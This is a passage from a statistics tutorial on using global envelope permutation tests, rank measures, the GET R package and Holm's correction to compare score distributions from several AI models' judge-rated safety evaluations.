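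If the observed curve leaves the band, the evaluator must have set it aside, because the band contains every curve the evaluator kept. The evaluator also set aside every curve at least as extreme. At most $\alpha N$ curves were set aside, so $p \le \alpha$.

Now suppose that $p \le \alpha$. Then at most $\alpha N$ curves, including the observed one, are at least as extreme as the observed curve, so the evaluator set them all aside. At the threshold where the observed curve has its most extreme rank, any curve farther out has an even smaller rank, so it is more extreme and was also set aside. No kept curve reaches as far as the observed curve there, so the observed curve lies outside the band.

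Myllymäki and Mrkvička (2024), in *GET*, call this equivalence the *intrinsic graphical interpretation*. Other ways of ordering curves lack it, so a curve can leave the band without being among the most extreme 5%, and the plot and the p-value can disagree.

### Why false alarms stay below the limit

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the two models have the same score distribution and the responses are independent, then, given the pooled scores, the real split and each shuffle are random draws from all possible splits. The observed curve is therefore equally likely to take any place in the ordering of the $N$ curves.

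Give every curve its own p-value, the share of curves at least as extreme as it is. At most $\alpha N$ curves can have a p-value of $\alpha$ or less. To see why, suppose that $k$ curves do, and take the least extreme of them. All $k$ are at least as extreme as this one, so its p-value is at least $k/N$. But its p-value is also at most $\alpha$, so $k$ is at most $\alpha N$. The observed curve is equally likely to be any of the $N$, and so

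$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{\alpha N}{N} = \alpha$$

This proof holds for any number of thresholds, any correlation between them and any shape of the score distribution, and it allows for ties. It works with any measure of extremeness that treats all curves alike, provided that the evaluator chooses the measure before seeing which curve is the real one.

The observed curve must be counted among the $N$ curves. If an evaluator leaves it out and compares it with 99 shuffled curves, it will be more extreme than all of them in about one test in 100 even when the models do not differ, and the p-value reported for that test will be zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that a random sample of shuffles keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ as long as the real labelling is included.

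The shuffles must also come from the full set of permissible relabellings. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (2019) explains that the guarantee holds because combining or undoing relabellings in this set always gives another relabelling in the set. Keeping only some shuffles, such as those that look well balanced, can break this property. When the models answer the same prompts, the permissible relabellings shuffle the model labels only within each prompt.

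Simulations by Myllymäki and colleagues agree with the proof. In each of six settings where the null hypothesis was true, they ran their rank-based test 1,000 times, and it rejected the hypothesis in 4.6% to 5.6% of runs. They used simulated point patterns, not model outputs. The guarantee covers only the complete null hypothesis. It limits the chance of reporting that identical models differ somewhere, but not the chance of naming a wrong threshold or pair when some real differences exist.

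### Ties

Judge scores are whole numbers, so many shuffled curves have the same gap at a threshold. The usual remedy is to give each tied curve the *mid-rank*, the average of the ranks that the tied curves occupy. If five curves share the largest gap, they occupy ranks 1 to 5 and each gets rank 3. This reduces the influence of thresholds where many curves tie.

Whole curves can still tie when mid-ranks are used. In the earlier example of ten responses per model, A never scored above 5 and B scored above 6 on half of its responses. The observed gap is widest at thresholds 5 and 6, where it equals 0.5. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 3,003 have a gap that large in the same direction. They share ranks 1 to 3,003, so their mid-rank is 1,502, which is the observed curve's extreme rank. Across all the splits, 5,632 have a smaller extreme rank and 8,374, including the real split, have the same one.

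The p-value would be 5,632/184,756, or 0.030, if none of the tied curves counted as at least as extreme, and 0.076 if all of them did. Myllymäki and colleagues call the corresponding tests liberal and conservative. The liberal test's error rate exceeds 5%, while the conservative test's stays within 5% but the test rejects too rarely because it counts every tied curve. When 0.05 lies between the two p-values, as here, the extreme rank does not determine whether the result is significant at the 5% level. More shuffles would not help, because the calculation already includes every split.

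Ties also appear when the test curve is long and there are few shuffles. In each comparison, one curve has the largest value and another the smallest, so with 90 comparisons up to 180 curves can have extreme rank 1. With 1,000 curves, the conservative p-value could be as high as 0.18 even for the most extreme curve. Correlation between the comparisons reduces the number of ties, but the problem can still be severe. *New methods for multiple testing in permutation inference* (Mrkvička, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 13 people with autism and 15 without at 175,493 locations. With 50,000 shuffles, the smallest-p-value method, which is equivalent to the extreme rank, gave a p-value of 0.592. A measure that breaks the ties gave 0.032 on the same shuffles.

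### Three ways to break ties

The *extreme rank length* looks beyond a curve's most extreme rank. It sorts the curve's ranks at all $d$ thresholds from smallest to largest:

$$\mathbf{R}_i = (R_{i[1]}, R_{i[2]}, \dots, R_{i[d]}), \qquad R_{i[1]} \le R_{i[2]} \le \dots \le R_{i[d]}$$

To compare two curves, take the first position at which their lists differ. The curve with the smaller rank there is more extreme. A curve with ranks 1, 1 and 4 is thus more extreme than one with ranks 1, 2 and 2. Writing $\mathbf{R}_j \prec \mathbf{R}_i$ when curve $j$ is more extreme than curve $i$, the measure is

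$$E_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}(\mathbf{R}_j \prec \mathbf{R}_i)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The *continuous rank* considers how far a value lies from its neighbours. Let $y_{[1]} \le \dots \le y_{[N]}$ be the sorted values at one threshold. The value in position $j$ gets the rank

$$c_{[j]} = j - 1 + \frac{y_{[j]} - y_{[j-1]}}{y_{[j+1]} - y_{[j-1]}}$$

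The formula needs a neighbour on each side, so the smallest and largest values have their own:

$$c_{[1]} = \exp\left(-\frac{y_{[2]} - y_{[1]}}{y_{[N]} - y_{[2]}}\right), \qquad c_{[N]} = N - \exp\left(-\frac{y_{[N]} - y_{[N-1]}}{y_{[N-1]} - y_{[1]}}\right)$$

Counting from the nearer end gives $C_i(t) = \min\{c_i(t), N - c_i(t)\}$, and the measure is the smallest $C_i(t)$ over the thresholds, divided by $N$. Smaller values are more extreme. If the other gaps at a threshold run from −0.2 to 0.2, a largest gap of 0.3 has $C_i(t) = \exp(-0.1/0.4) \approx 0.78$, and a largest gap of 0.6 has 0.37. Tied gaps all get their mid-rank minus one half.

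The *area* measure combines both ideas. It starts from the extreme rank and subtracts the average amount by which the continuous ranks fall below it:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{t} \bigl(R_i - C_i(t)\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}\bigl(C_i(t) < R_i\bigr)\right)$$

Curves that are extreme at many thresholds, or by a wide margin, get smaller values.

In the ten-response example, the measures give different p-values for the same data:

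| Measure | Splits at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rank (conservative) | 14,006 | 0.076 |
| Continuous rank | 14,006 | 0.076 |
| Area | 9,256 | 0.0501 |
| Extreme rank length | 8,856 | 0.048 |
| Extreme rank length, without threshold 6 | 9,574 | 0.052 |

The continuous rank breaks no relevant ties here because the tied gaps are exactly equal, leaving no distance to measure. The area measure can only count the thresholds at which a curve reaches its extreme rank. The extreme rank length separates the curves further by comparing their remaining ranks. As the last row shows, thresholds 5 and 6 are the same comparison in this example, so including both counts it twice. An evaluator must therefore fix the measure and the thresholds in advance, and should treat a result this close to 0.05 as borderline.

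Even so, all of these p-values are far below the 0.29 that a Bonferroni correction for nine thresholds would give. Threshold 6 alone gave a p-value of 0.033, and searching the whole scale with the extreme rank length raises it by about 0.02.

The example also shows that the p-value and the plot can disagree when values are tied. With the extreme rank length, the p-value is below 0.05, yet the observed curve never leaves the band. Another 400 splits have the same gap of 0.5 at thresholds 5 and 6 but are less extreme elsewhere. There are too many of them to exclude, so the band extends to 0.5 at those thresholds and the observed curve only touches its edge. Myllymäki and Mrkvička warn that this can happen wherever values are tied. An exit from the band still implies $p \le \alpha$, because that half of the argument did not assume distinct values. But $p \le \alpha$ no longer implies an exit,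 so the evaluator should base the decision on the p-value.

Larger samples make the gaps less coarse in the middle of the scale but not necessarily in the severe tail. If two models produce five severe outputs between them, the gap at the severe threshold can take only six values, whether the evaluator collected 200 responses or 20,000.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the kind of difference. In *Comparison of non-parametric global envelopes*, Myllymäki and Mrkvička (2020) simulated sets of 20 to 10,240 curves, added a bump to one random curve in each set, and recorded how often each measure detected it. The extreme rank length best detected a low bump along the whole curve, closely followed by the area measure. For a higher bump over a tenth of the curve, the best measure depended on the correlation. The continuous rank beat the area measure on strongly correlated curves,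 but the area measure did fairly well throughout. With enough curves, all the rank measures gave the same result. Without a bump, the extreme rank flagged the curve in 0% to 5.1% of runs and the others in 3.5% to 6.7%.

For judge scores, the extreme rank length with many shuffles is a reasonable default, because shuffling stored scores takes little compute and exact ties weaken the continuous rank. A rise in severe outputs resembles the narrow bump, since it may move only the last few thresholds, so the continuous rank or the area measure would be preferable if shuffles were scarce.

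Some envelopes use less information than the full set of ranks. The *studentized* envelope divides each curve's distance from the mean by the standard deviation at that threshold and takes the largest result. The *directional quantile* envelope scales by upper and lower quantiles instead, so it can be asymmetric. For the membrane particles, both envelopes with 99 simulations reasonably approximated the rank envelope with 2,499. They are useful mainly when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

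### How many shuffles

A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with $s$ shuffles is $1/(s+1)$. A convenient choice of $s$ makes $\alpha(s+1)$ a whole number, as 999 and 9,999 do. *On spatial point processes with composition-valued marks* (2025) notes that the error rate then equals $\alpha$ exactly if there are no ties. With 30 shuffles, an evaluator could set aside only one of the 31 curves, and the real level would be 3.2%.

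Few shuffles also make the p-value imprecise. Near 0.05, its standard error is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{s}}$$

which is about 0.007 for 999 shuffles and 0.002 for 9,999. Two analysts who each run 999 shuffles on the same scores could easily get 0.045 and 0.055. With coarse scores the variation can be larger, because the shuffles also determine which tied groups get the smaller mid-ranks.

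For the extreme rank, Myllymäki and colleagues recommend at least 2,500 simulations at the 5% level, which usually kept the liberal and conservative p-values within 0.01 of each other. Their curves were smooth and had no ties at single points, so the advice only partly applies to judge scores. I would use 9,999 shuffles for any reported result, since shuffling requires no new model responses and the curves are short. The brain-scan analysis took ten hours on a laptop with up to 100,000 shuffles, but its curves had 175,493 values, compared with 90 for five models on a ten-point scale. The evaluator should fix the number of shuffles beforehand and not keep rerunning the test until the p-value falls below 0.05.

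### Software

The standard implementation is GET, Myllymäki and Mrkvička's free package for the statistical language R. It offers all the envelopes described here, one-sided or two-sided. The user gives its main function, `global_envelope_test()`, the observed curve and the shuffled ones. By default the function uses the extreme rank length at the 5% level. Anyone using other software should check what kind of band it draws. The R package spatstat, for example, draws pointwise envelopes by default and offers Ripley's constant-width band as an option.

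A second function in GET, `GET.distrequal()`, does the shuffling itself and tests whether two or more samples come from the same distribution. Myllymäki and Mrkvička demonstrate it on the heights of 54 girls and 39 boys, with 1,999 shuffles. At age 10, the p-value was 0.312, and both groups' curves stayed inside the band. At age 14, it was 0.001, and the clearest difference was that far fewer girls than boys reached about 175 cm. An evaluator could replace the heights with judge scores and the two groups with models. The function's default test curve is made of each group's empirical distribution function, placed end to end, rather than the gap between the groups.

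## Choosing the curve to test and reading the plot

A global envelope limits false alarms for any curve that the evaluator can recompute after each shuffle. But the choice of curve determines which differences the test is likely to detect and what people can learn from the plot. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (Konstantinou, Mrkvička and Myllymäki, 2024) compared five curves for testing whether samples come from the same distribution.

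### Five curves

The simplest curve places the models' empirical distribution functions end to end. For models A and B on a ten-point scale, it is

$$\left(\hat F_A(1), \dots, \hat F_A(9),\ \hat F_B(1), \dots, \hat F_B(9)\right)$$

An alternative is $D(t)$, the gap between the two functions. With only two models, both curves give the same p-value on the same shuffles. To see why, let $\hat F$ be the distribution function of all the responses pooled together, which shuffling does not change, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of responses. Then

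$$\hat F_A(t) - \hat F(t) = \frac{n_B}{n_A + n_B}\, D(t)$$

With two models, A's function is high exactly when the gap is high, and B's function is then low, so every shuffle gets the same two-sided ranks with either curve. With three or more models, the two curves can give different results.

The *quantile–quantile curve* compares scores instead of shares. Let $\hat F^{-1}(u)$ be the lowest score $t$ for which at least a share $u$ of the responses score $t$ or less. The curve is

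$$Q(t) = \hat F_B^{-1}\bigl(\hat F_A(t)\bigr)$$

If 90% of A's responses score 5 or less, and the lowest score that covers 90% of B's responses is 7, then $Q(5) = 7$. When the two models have similar score distributions, $Q(t)$ is close to $t$. The shift curve, a variant, plots $Q(t) - t$, the number of points by which B's score exceeds A's at the same percentile.

A *density curve* is a smoothed histogram. It replaces each of a model's $n$ scores $x_i$ with a small bell curve $K$ and adds them up:

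$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{b}\right)$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets the width of the bells, and so the amount of smoothing.

*Quantile regression* estimates how a quantile depends on other variables. When the only variable is which model wrote the response, the coefficient is the difference between that model's quantile and a reference model's. With A as the reference,

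$$\hat\beta(\tau) = \hat F_B^{-1}(\tau) - \hat F_A^{-1}(\tau)$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, for example, it is the difference between the medians.

All five curves extend to several models. Distribution functions and densities need one panel per model, and quantile regression needs one for each model other than the reference. Gaps and quantile–quantile curves need one for each pair of models. With five models, that means about 5 panels for the first three kinds of curve and 10 for the pairwise kinds. With twenty models, it means about 20 and 190. A single band covers all the panels, so the false-alarm limit applies to the whole figure. A curve that leaves the band in one panel does not necessarily support a claim about that particular pair, because the ordinary band limits false alarms only when all the models are alike.

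With one segment per model, the band for each distribution function is centred on the pooled distribution. One very harmful model shifts that centre towards its own distribution, which can make the other models look unusually safe.

### Testing several curves together

An evaluator who does not know what kind of difference to expect can test several curves at once. If the evaluator placed them end to end, a curve with 100 values would have more chances to be extreme than a curve with nine. Myllymäki and Mrkvička avoid this with a two-step procedure:

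1. For each type of curve separately, order the observed curve and the shuffled ones from most to least extreme, using a measure such as the extreme rank length.
2. List each shuffle's places in these orderings, and order the lists by the extreme rank length, counting only low places as extreme.

The evaluator then sets aside the most extreme shuffles and, for each type of curve, draws one band around the rest. Each type has equal weight, however many values it contains.

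Suppose there are 1,000 arrangements, including the real one, and no ties. The real one is the 12th most extreme by its distribution functions but only the 300th by its densities. The p-value from the distribution functions alone would be 0.012. In the combined ordering, the 11 arrangements with more extreme distribution functions still rank ahead of the real one, and up to 12 others can join them because of their densities. The combined p-value therefore lies between 0.012 and 0.024. Adding a second type of curve at most about doubles the p-value when only one type shows the difference. Testing both separately and reporting the smaller p-value would avoid this increase, but the false-alarm rate could then exceed 5%.

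Konstantinou and colleagues used the two-step procedure to compare the sepal lengths of three iris species, with 50 flowers per species. They combined three quantile–quantile panels, one per pair of species, with three density panels, one per species. The p-value was 0.003, and the shape of the plot indicates that the species differ mainly in mean and spread.

### Which curve detects which difference

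To measure power, Konstantinou and colleagues simulated pairs of samples with 10, 50, 100 or 200 observations each. They repeated every setting 1,000 times, with 5,000 permutations per test, and ordered the curves by extreme rank length. They tested each of the five curves alone and in two combinations: quantile–quantile with density, and all the curves except quantile regression. They compared these tests with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which has a constant-width band.

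Konstantinou and colleagues first checked the false-alarm rate on pairs of samples from the same normal distribution. In their graph, the rate lies between about 4% and 6.5% for all the envelope tests, which is roughly the variation expected around a true rate of 5% in 1,000 repetitions.

They then simulated five kinds of difference, in each case comparing a normal distribution with another:

| Difference | Second distribution | Most powerful curve | Least powerful curve | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
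|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Student's t, which has heavier tails | Quantile–quantile | Density | Far less powerful |
| Mean | Normal, 0.3 standard deviations higher | Quantile regression | Density | Less powerful than most |
| Variance | Normal, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1 | Quantile–quantile | Distribution functions, by a small margin | Less powerful |
| Mixture | Two normal peaks, at −1 and 1 | Density | Quantile–quantile | No separate comment |
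| Skewness | Log-normal, with about the same mean and spread | Density up to 100 observations, quantile–quantile at 200 | Not named | Less powerful |

The quantile–quantile curve was the most powerful for detecting differences in the tails and the least powerful for detecting two peaks. The reverse was true of the density curve. The combinations of curves were always nearly as powerful as the best single curve. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore recommend combining the quantile–quantile and density curves when nobody knows in advance how the distributions differ. For comparisons of many samples, they recommend densities, quantile regression or distribution functions, because those need only about one panel per sample.

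The paper's discussion concludes that the envelope tests beat the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in every setting, but for the mean shift the paper reports only that "the majority" of them did. The comparison also favours the envelope tests because it used the large-sample version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tends to reject too rarely when samples are small. The simulation did not include the permutation version, so some of the envelope tests' advantage may come from their use of permutations rather than from the shape of the band.

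The simulation also included no other competing tests. For the mean shift with 200 observations per sample, an ordinary t-test would have a power of about 85% (a calculation not in the paper), while every test in the published graph stays below 80%. A developer who cares only about the mean would therefore do better to test it directly.

All the power results come from comparisons of two equal-sized samples of continuous data, so they do not show which curve is best for comparing five models or for safety scores that are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

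### Scores from 1 to 10

Shuffling remains valid when whole-number scores produce ties, whereas the large-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes continuous data. But two of the curves that did well in the simulation, quantile–quantile and density, work poorly on a ten-point scale.

Curves built on quantiles can exaggerate a trivial change in the scores and miss a large one. Model A from the earlier comparison of means and tails has 100 responses at score 2 and 100 at score 4, so its median is 2 by the definition above. If one response moves from 2 to 4, the median becomes 4. If instead 99 of the responses at 4 move to 2, the median stays at 2.

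Quantile–quantile curves also show little about how often severe outputs occur. If A never scores above 4, then $\hat F_A(4) = 1$, and $Q(4)$ is B's highest score, which is 10 whether B scored 10 once in 200 responses or 25 times. In the simulation, the quantile–quantile curve probably did well on tails because heavy-tailed samples contain values far outside the normal range, which a scale that stops at 10 does not allow.

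Density estimates have a different problem. The bandwidth depends on the spread of each model's scores, so the same number of responses at a score can produce peaks of different heights. In that comparison, model B has 175 responses at score 2 and 25 at score 10. Silverman's rule, the usual bandwidth formula and the one used in the simulation, gives 0.31 for A and 0.83 for B in R's default version. The estimated density at score 2 is then 0.64 for A and 0.42 for B, although B has far more responses there. B's curve also extends above 10, the maximum possible score. A permutation test on these curves would still be valid, but anyone who read the plot as the distribution of the scores would be misled.

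Comparing distribution functions at the nine thresholds avoids these problems. The nine values determine the whole score distribution, and there is no bandwidth to choose. Each value is a share of responses, so an evaluator can compare a gap with a margin in percentage points. Konstantinou and colleagues did not simulate scores of this kind, so their results do not show whether this choice also improves the test's power.

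The natural replacement for a density is the share of responses at each score, $\hat F(t) - \hat F(t-1)$. It shows separate peaks clearly but splits the severe tail across several scores. Suppose two models give 200 responses each, and one has two outputs at each of the scores 7, 8, 9 and 10 while the other has none. Comparing the distribution functions at threshold 6 sets eight severe outputs against none and gives a p-value of 0.007, whereas comparing the shares at any one of these scores sets two against none and gives 0.50. An evaluator who expects an extra peak can combine both curves with the two-step procedure, but distribution functions should come first.

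If the scores are finer, for example from 0 to 100 or averaged over many judgements, densities and quantiles become useful again.

### Reading the plot by its pattern

A plot from GET shows the observed curve as a solid line, the centre of the null distribution as a dashed line and the band in grey. Red dots mark the points where the observed curve leaves the band.

The meaning of a line above or below the band depends on which curve is plotted. In a plot of one model's distribution function, a line below the band at score $t$ means that more of the model's responses score above $t$ than expected, which is bad if higher scores mean more harm. In a plot of $D(t) = \hat F_A(t) - \hat F_B(t)$, a line above the band at $t$ means that B has more responses scoring above $t$ than A.

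The shape of the gap indicates how the models differ. Suppose that 10% of A's responses score 2, 20% score 3, 40% score 4, 20% score 5 and 10% score 6. The table gives the gap $D(t)$, in percentage points, for four versions of B:

| Model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: every score is one point higher | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
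| Wider spread: scores from 1 to 7, same mean | −10 | −15 | −10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two peaks: at scores 2 and 6, same mean | −10 | −30 | −20 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavier severe tail: 5% of responses move from 4 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

**A shift** keeps the gap on one side of zero. The curve runs parallel to the diagonal in the quantile–quantile plot and is roughly flat in quantile regression. With a simulated mean shift of 0.3, the regression coefficient was close to 0.3 at most quantiles. If B's curve is shifted towards higher scores, B is more harmful at every level of severity.

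**A wider spread** makes the gap cross zero. B has more very low scores and more high ones, so the average can stay the same while the worst responses get worse. The quantile–quantile curve is steeper than the diagonal. A simulated difference in the tails looked nearly the same, but the curve went outside the band over a shorter range, towards the ends.

**A second peak** is hard to recognise from distribution functions. In the table, the gap it produces has the same signs as the gap from a wider spread and differs only in size. Konstantinou and colleagues likewise found S-shaped curves for their two-peaked mixture in every plot except the density, which showed both peaks directly. For judge scores, the share of responses at each score also shows the peaks directly. Here 40% of A's responses score 4, compared with none of B's. A model that usually refuses a request but otherwise complies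 fully could produce this pattern, and its average score would then describe almost none of its responses.

**A heavier severe tail** produces a small gap that persists to the right. The gap is 5 points from threshold 4 to threshold 8, but the evidence for a difference is stronger at the higher thresholds. With 200 responses per model, a test at threshold 4 alone would give a p-value of about 0.3, because many responses fall on both sides of the threshold and the gap varies widely between shuffles. At thresholds 6 to 8, B has ten responses above the threshold and A has none, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The band is narrow there, so the curve leaves it. Comparing the distance between the curve and the edge of the band reveals this difference, which a reader looking for the largest gap would miss.

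These patterns are clearest in large samples. Konstantinou and colleagues used 1,000 observations per sample in their illustrations so that every curve would leave its band. With 100 or 200 responses per model, the curve for a model with more widely spread scores might leave the band on only one side and look like a shift. The red dots mark where the evidence of a difference is strongest, but the difference may extend beyond them.

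Statistical significance does not measure the size of a difference. Mrkvička and colleagues recommend plotting the effect size itself, so that people can see its magnitude and direction alongside the band. In their data on population growth, the curve for Europe and North America was only just above the band from 1998 onwards, but the effect was large. Countries whose GDP was one standard deviation higher had population growth about one standard deviation higher. Large samples can also make a trivial gap significant, so an evaluator should compare the gap itself with the margin chosen beforehand.

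### A curve inside the band

Myllymäki and Mrkvička tested the heights of 54 girls and 39 boys with distribution functions. Konstantinou and colleagues retested the same heights with the combined quantile–quantile and density curves and 1,000 permutations. At age 14, the p-value was 0.02, and both types of curve again showed a shortage of girls above 175 cm.

At age 10, the p-value was 0.348, and all the curves stayed inside their bands. These data are compatible with equal height distributions, but also with a noticeable difference between the two groups. If heights at that age have a standard deviation of about 6 cm, even a direct test of means on so few children would miss a true difference of 2.5 cm about half of the time. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the result to indicate that the two distributions "are the same".

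When the curves of two AI models stay inside the band, the band's width gives a rough idea of how large a difference the test could have missed. Showing that the models are alike still requires an equivalence test.

In the height data, the choice of curve made little difference at age 10, where distribution functions gave a p-value of 0.312, but more at age 14, where they gave 0.001 instead of 0.02. Both choices lead to the same decisions at the 5% level here, but they might not in a closer case, so the evaluator should choose the curve before seeing any results.

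### Settings for judge scores

GET's function `GET.distrequal()` offers all of these curves. According to its help page, *GET.distrequal*, the default number of permutations is $1{,}000n - 1$ for $n$ models, or 1,000 per pair minus one if the user requests pairwise contrasts:

| Models | Default permutations | With pairwise contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,999 | 999 |
| 5 | 4,999 | 9,999 |
| 10 | 9,999 | 44,999 |

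For two models, both defaults are well below the 9,999 shuffles recommended earlier, so it is better to set the number explicitly.

Two other defaults suit continuous data better than judge scores. The function evaluates distribution functions at 100 equally spaced points between the lowest and highest scores in the data. If the scores run from 1 to 10, this repeats each of the nine thresholds about eleven times, which does little harm. But if no response scores 10, the points run from 1 to 9, and each of the eight remaining thresholds appears 12 or 13 times. With the extreme rank length, these unequal repeats can change a borderline result, as the duplicate threshold did in the ten-response example.

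For quantile regression, the default quantiles run only from 0.1 to 0.9, so a model can produce severe outputs in 9% of its responses without affecting the curve. An evaluator who uses this curve for safety scores would have to extend the range, and would still face the jumps described above.

For independent samples of responses on a ten-point scale, a suitable call is

`GET.distrequal(scores, r = 1:9, nsim = 9999)`

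where `scores` is a list with one set of scores per model. The argument `r = 1:9` makes the function use each threshold exactly once. To test only the severe thresholds, the evaluator can write `r = 6:9` instead. Shares at each score are not among the built-in curves, so an evaluator who wants them must compute them for the real labels and for every shuffle, and pass the results to `global_envelope_test()`. That function also accepts several sets of curves and combines them in two steps by default.

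## Saying which models differ and at which scores

Suppose an evaluator compares five models with one global envelope over all ten pairs, and the curve leaves the envelope only for models A and B, at thresholds 7 to 9. This result supports the claim that the five models are not all alike, but the envelope's guarantee does not cover the more useful claim that B scores above 7 more often than A.

### Weak and strong control

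For each pair of models and each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the two models' true distribution functions are equal at that threshold. If some models differ, some hypotheses are true and others are false. A method has *weak control* of the family-wise error rate if the chance of any false alarm stays within the limit when all the hypotheses are true. It has *strong control* if that chance stays within the limit no matter which hypotheses are true.

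In *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, Goldman and Kaplan (2017) show that a method with weak control can still make false claims often. Suppose an analyst runs one overall test at the 5% level and, if it rejects, reports a difference at every point of the distribution. This method has weak control because, if the distributions are identical, it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. But if the distributions differ only at some points and the test detects this 80% of the time, the analyst falsely reports differences at the other points 80% of the time.

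An envelope is much more selective than that. But shuffling all the models together directly guarantees only weak control, because the labels are exchangeable only if all the models are alike. One unusual model breaks this condition, even for comparisons between the other models.

### A false alarm between two equal models

In an invented example, 20 models give 200 responses each. Two of the models score above some threshold half of the time, and the other 18 never do. These two models are equally bad, so any reported difference between them is a false alarm.

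The gap between these two models has a standard deviation that depends only on their own rate of 50%. Pooled shuffling mixes in the responses of the 18 safe models, so the shuffled gaps behave as if both models had the pooled rate of 5%:

$$\text{real: } \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.050 \qquad \text{shuffled: } \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 0.022$$

A Bonferroni-type band for 190 pairs extends 3.65 standard deviations to either side of zero. With the standard deviation obtained by shuffling, that is about 8 percentage points instead of the correct 18. Since 8 points is 1.59 of the real standard deviations, the difference between the two equal models falls outside the band about 11% of the time, although the nominal family-wise rate is 5%. A global envelope is slightly narrower than a Bonferroni band, which would raise the figure to about 12%. These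 figures come from an illustrative calculation using a normal approximation, not from a published result.

This false alarm would matter in practice, because it singles out one of two equally bad models as the worst of the 20.

Pooling can also hide real differences. If 18 models exceeded the threshold half the time, the band for every pair would extend about 18 points. An evaluator would then miss the difference between a model with ten severe outputs in 200 responses and a model with none, even though a test of those two models alone gives a p-value of 0.002.

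A common remedy is to *studentize* each gap, which means dividing it by a standard error estimated from the two models being compared. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) reports simulations of one-sided tests of medians at the 5% level. When two populations had the same median but different spreads, the ordinary permutation test rejected about 22% of the time, and the studentized version rejected about 5% of the time in large samples.

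*Covariance Correction for Permutation Statistics in Multiple Testing Problems* (Munko and Sattler, 2026) points out that studentizing corrects the variance of each comparison but not the dependence between comparisons. The shuffled gaps generally have the wrong dependence when an analyst compares all pairs of more than two groups. The paper's method adjusts these gaps so that their covariances match those estimated for the real gaps. It takes much less computation than an existing alternative that runs a bootstrap inside every shuffle, but its guarantee for unequal groups holds only in large samples.

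Both remedies work poorly in the severe tail. A model with no severe outputs has an estimated variance of zero there, and a handful of severe outputs is too few for a normal approximation.

### The functional analysis of variance

Functional analysis of variance compares groups of curves as ordinary analysis of variance compares groups of numbers. Mrkvička, Myllymäki and colleagues (2016), in *A One-way ANOVA Test for Functional Data with Graphical Interpretation*, built a global envelope for it. They take the difference between the mean curves of each pair of groups, place these differences end to end, shuffle whole curves among all the groups, and draw one band. The places where the observed differences leave the band indicate which groups differ and where on the curves, so no separate follow-up test is needed.

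Score distributions fit this scheme because a model's empirical distribution function is the mean of one step curve per response. Each curve equals 0 below the response's score and 1 at or above it.

Their example concerns the central government's share of public spending in 29 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They divided the countries into three groups: long-standing members of the European Community; later joiners, plus Norway and Switzerland; and Central and Eastern European countries. With 9,999 shuffles, the p-value for the pairwise differences was 0.021. The observed differences left the envelope only in 2006, in the comparison between the long-standing members and the Central and Eastern European countries.

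Mrkvička and colleagues describe this pairwise comparison as having exactly the chosen error rate. Their proof assumes that all the curves come from the same distribution, so it establishes only weak control. Comparing the groups pair by pair is still reasonable in large samples if the groups differ only in their means. A group with an unusual mean increases the spread of the shuffled curves, which widens the band and makes false alarms between the other groups less likely.

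Safety scores rarely meet that condition. The variance of a share $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so two models with different shares above a threshold usually have different variances. Mrkvička and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each group's curves by their standard deviation, but this means dividing by zero wherever a model has no severe outputs.

Comparing many groups also requires more permutations. In one simulation with ten groups, the pairwise version had a power of 36% with 2,000 permutations and 69% with 10,000. *A nonparametric graphical tests of significance in functional GLM* (Mrkvička, Roskovec and Rost, 2019) extends the test so that it can adjust for other variables, but the error rate is then only approximately correct.

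### Shuffling two models at a time

The simplest repair is to leave the other models out of the shuffle. *Functional Response Designs via the Analytic Permutation Test* (2020) does this for groups of curves and lets the analyst choose the correction for multiple tests. With global envelopes and Holm's correction, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each pair of models, take only their responses, shuffle the two labels, and compute the envelope's p-value over all nine thresholds.
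2. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Report a difference for every pair before it.

With three models and these invented p-values, Holm's correction finds three differences and Bonferroni's only one:

| Pair | p-value | Holm's limit | Bonferroni's limit |
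|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 0.004 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| B–C | 0.020 | 0.0250 | 0.0167 |
| A–B | 0.040 | 0.0500 | 0.0167 |

Holm's correction gives strong control regardless of how the pairs overlap. Suppose $m_0$ of the pairs are truly equal. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least $m_0$ pairs are still untested, so the p-value limit is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ equal pairs has a p-value at or below $0.05/m_0$ is at most 5%.

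In the 20-model example, the band for the two bad models would now be based on their own rate of 50%. Even after Holm's correction had removed the 36 real differences, their limit would be 0.05/154, or 0.03%.

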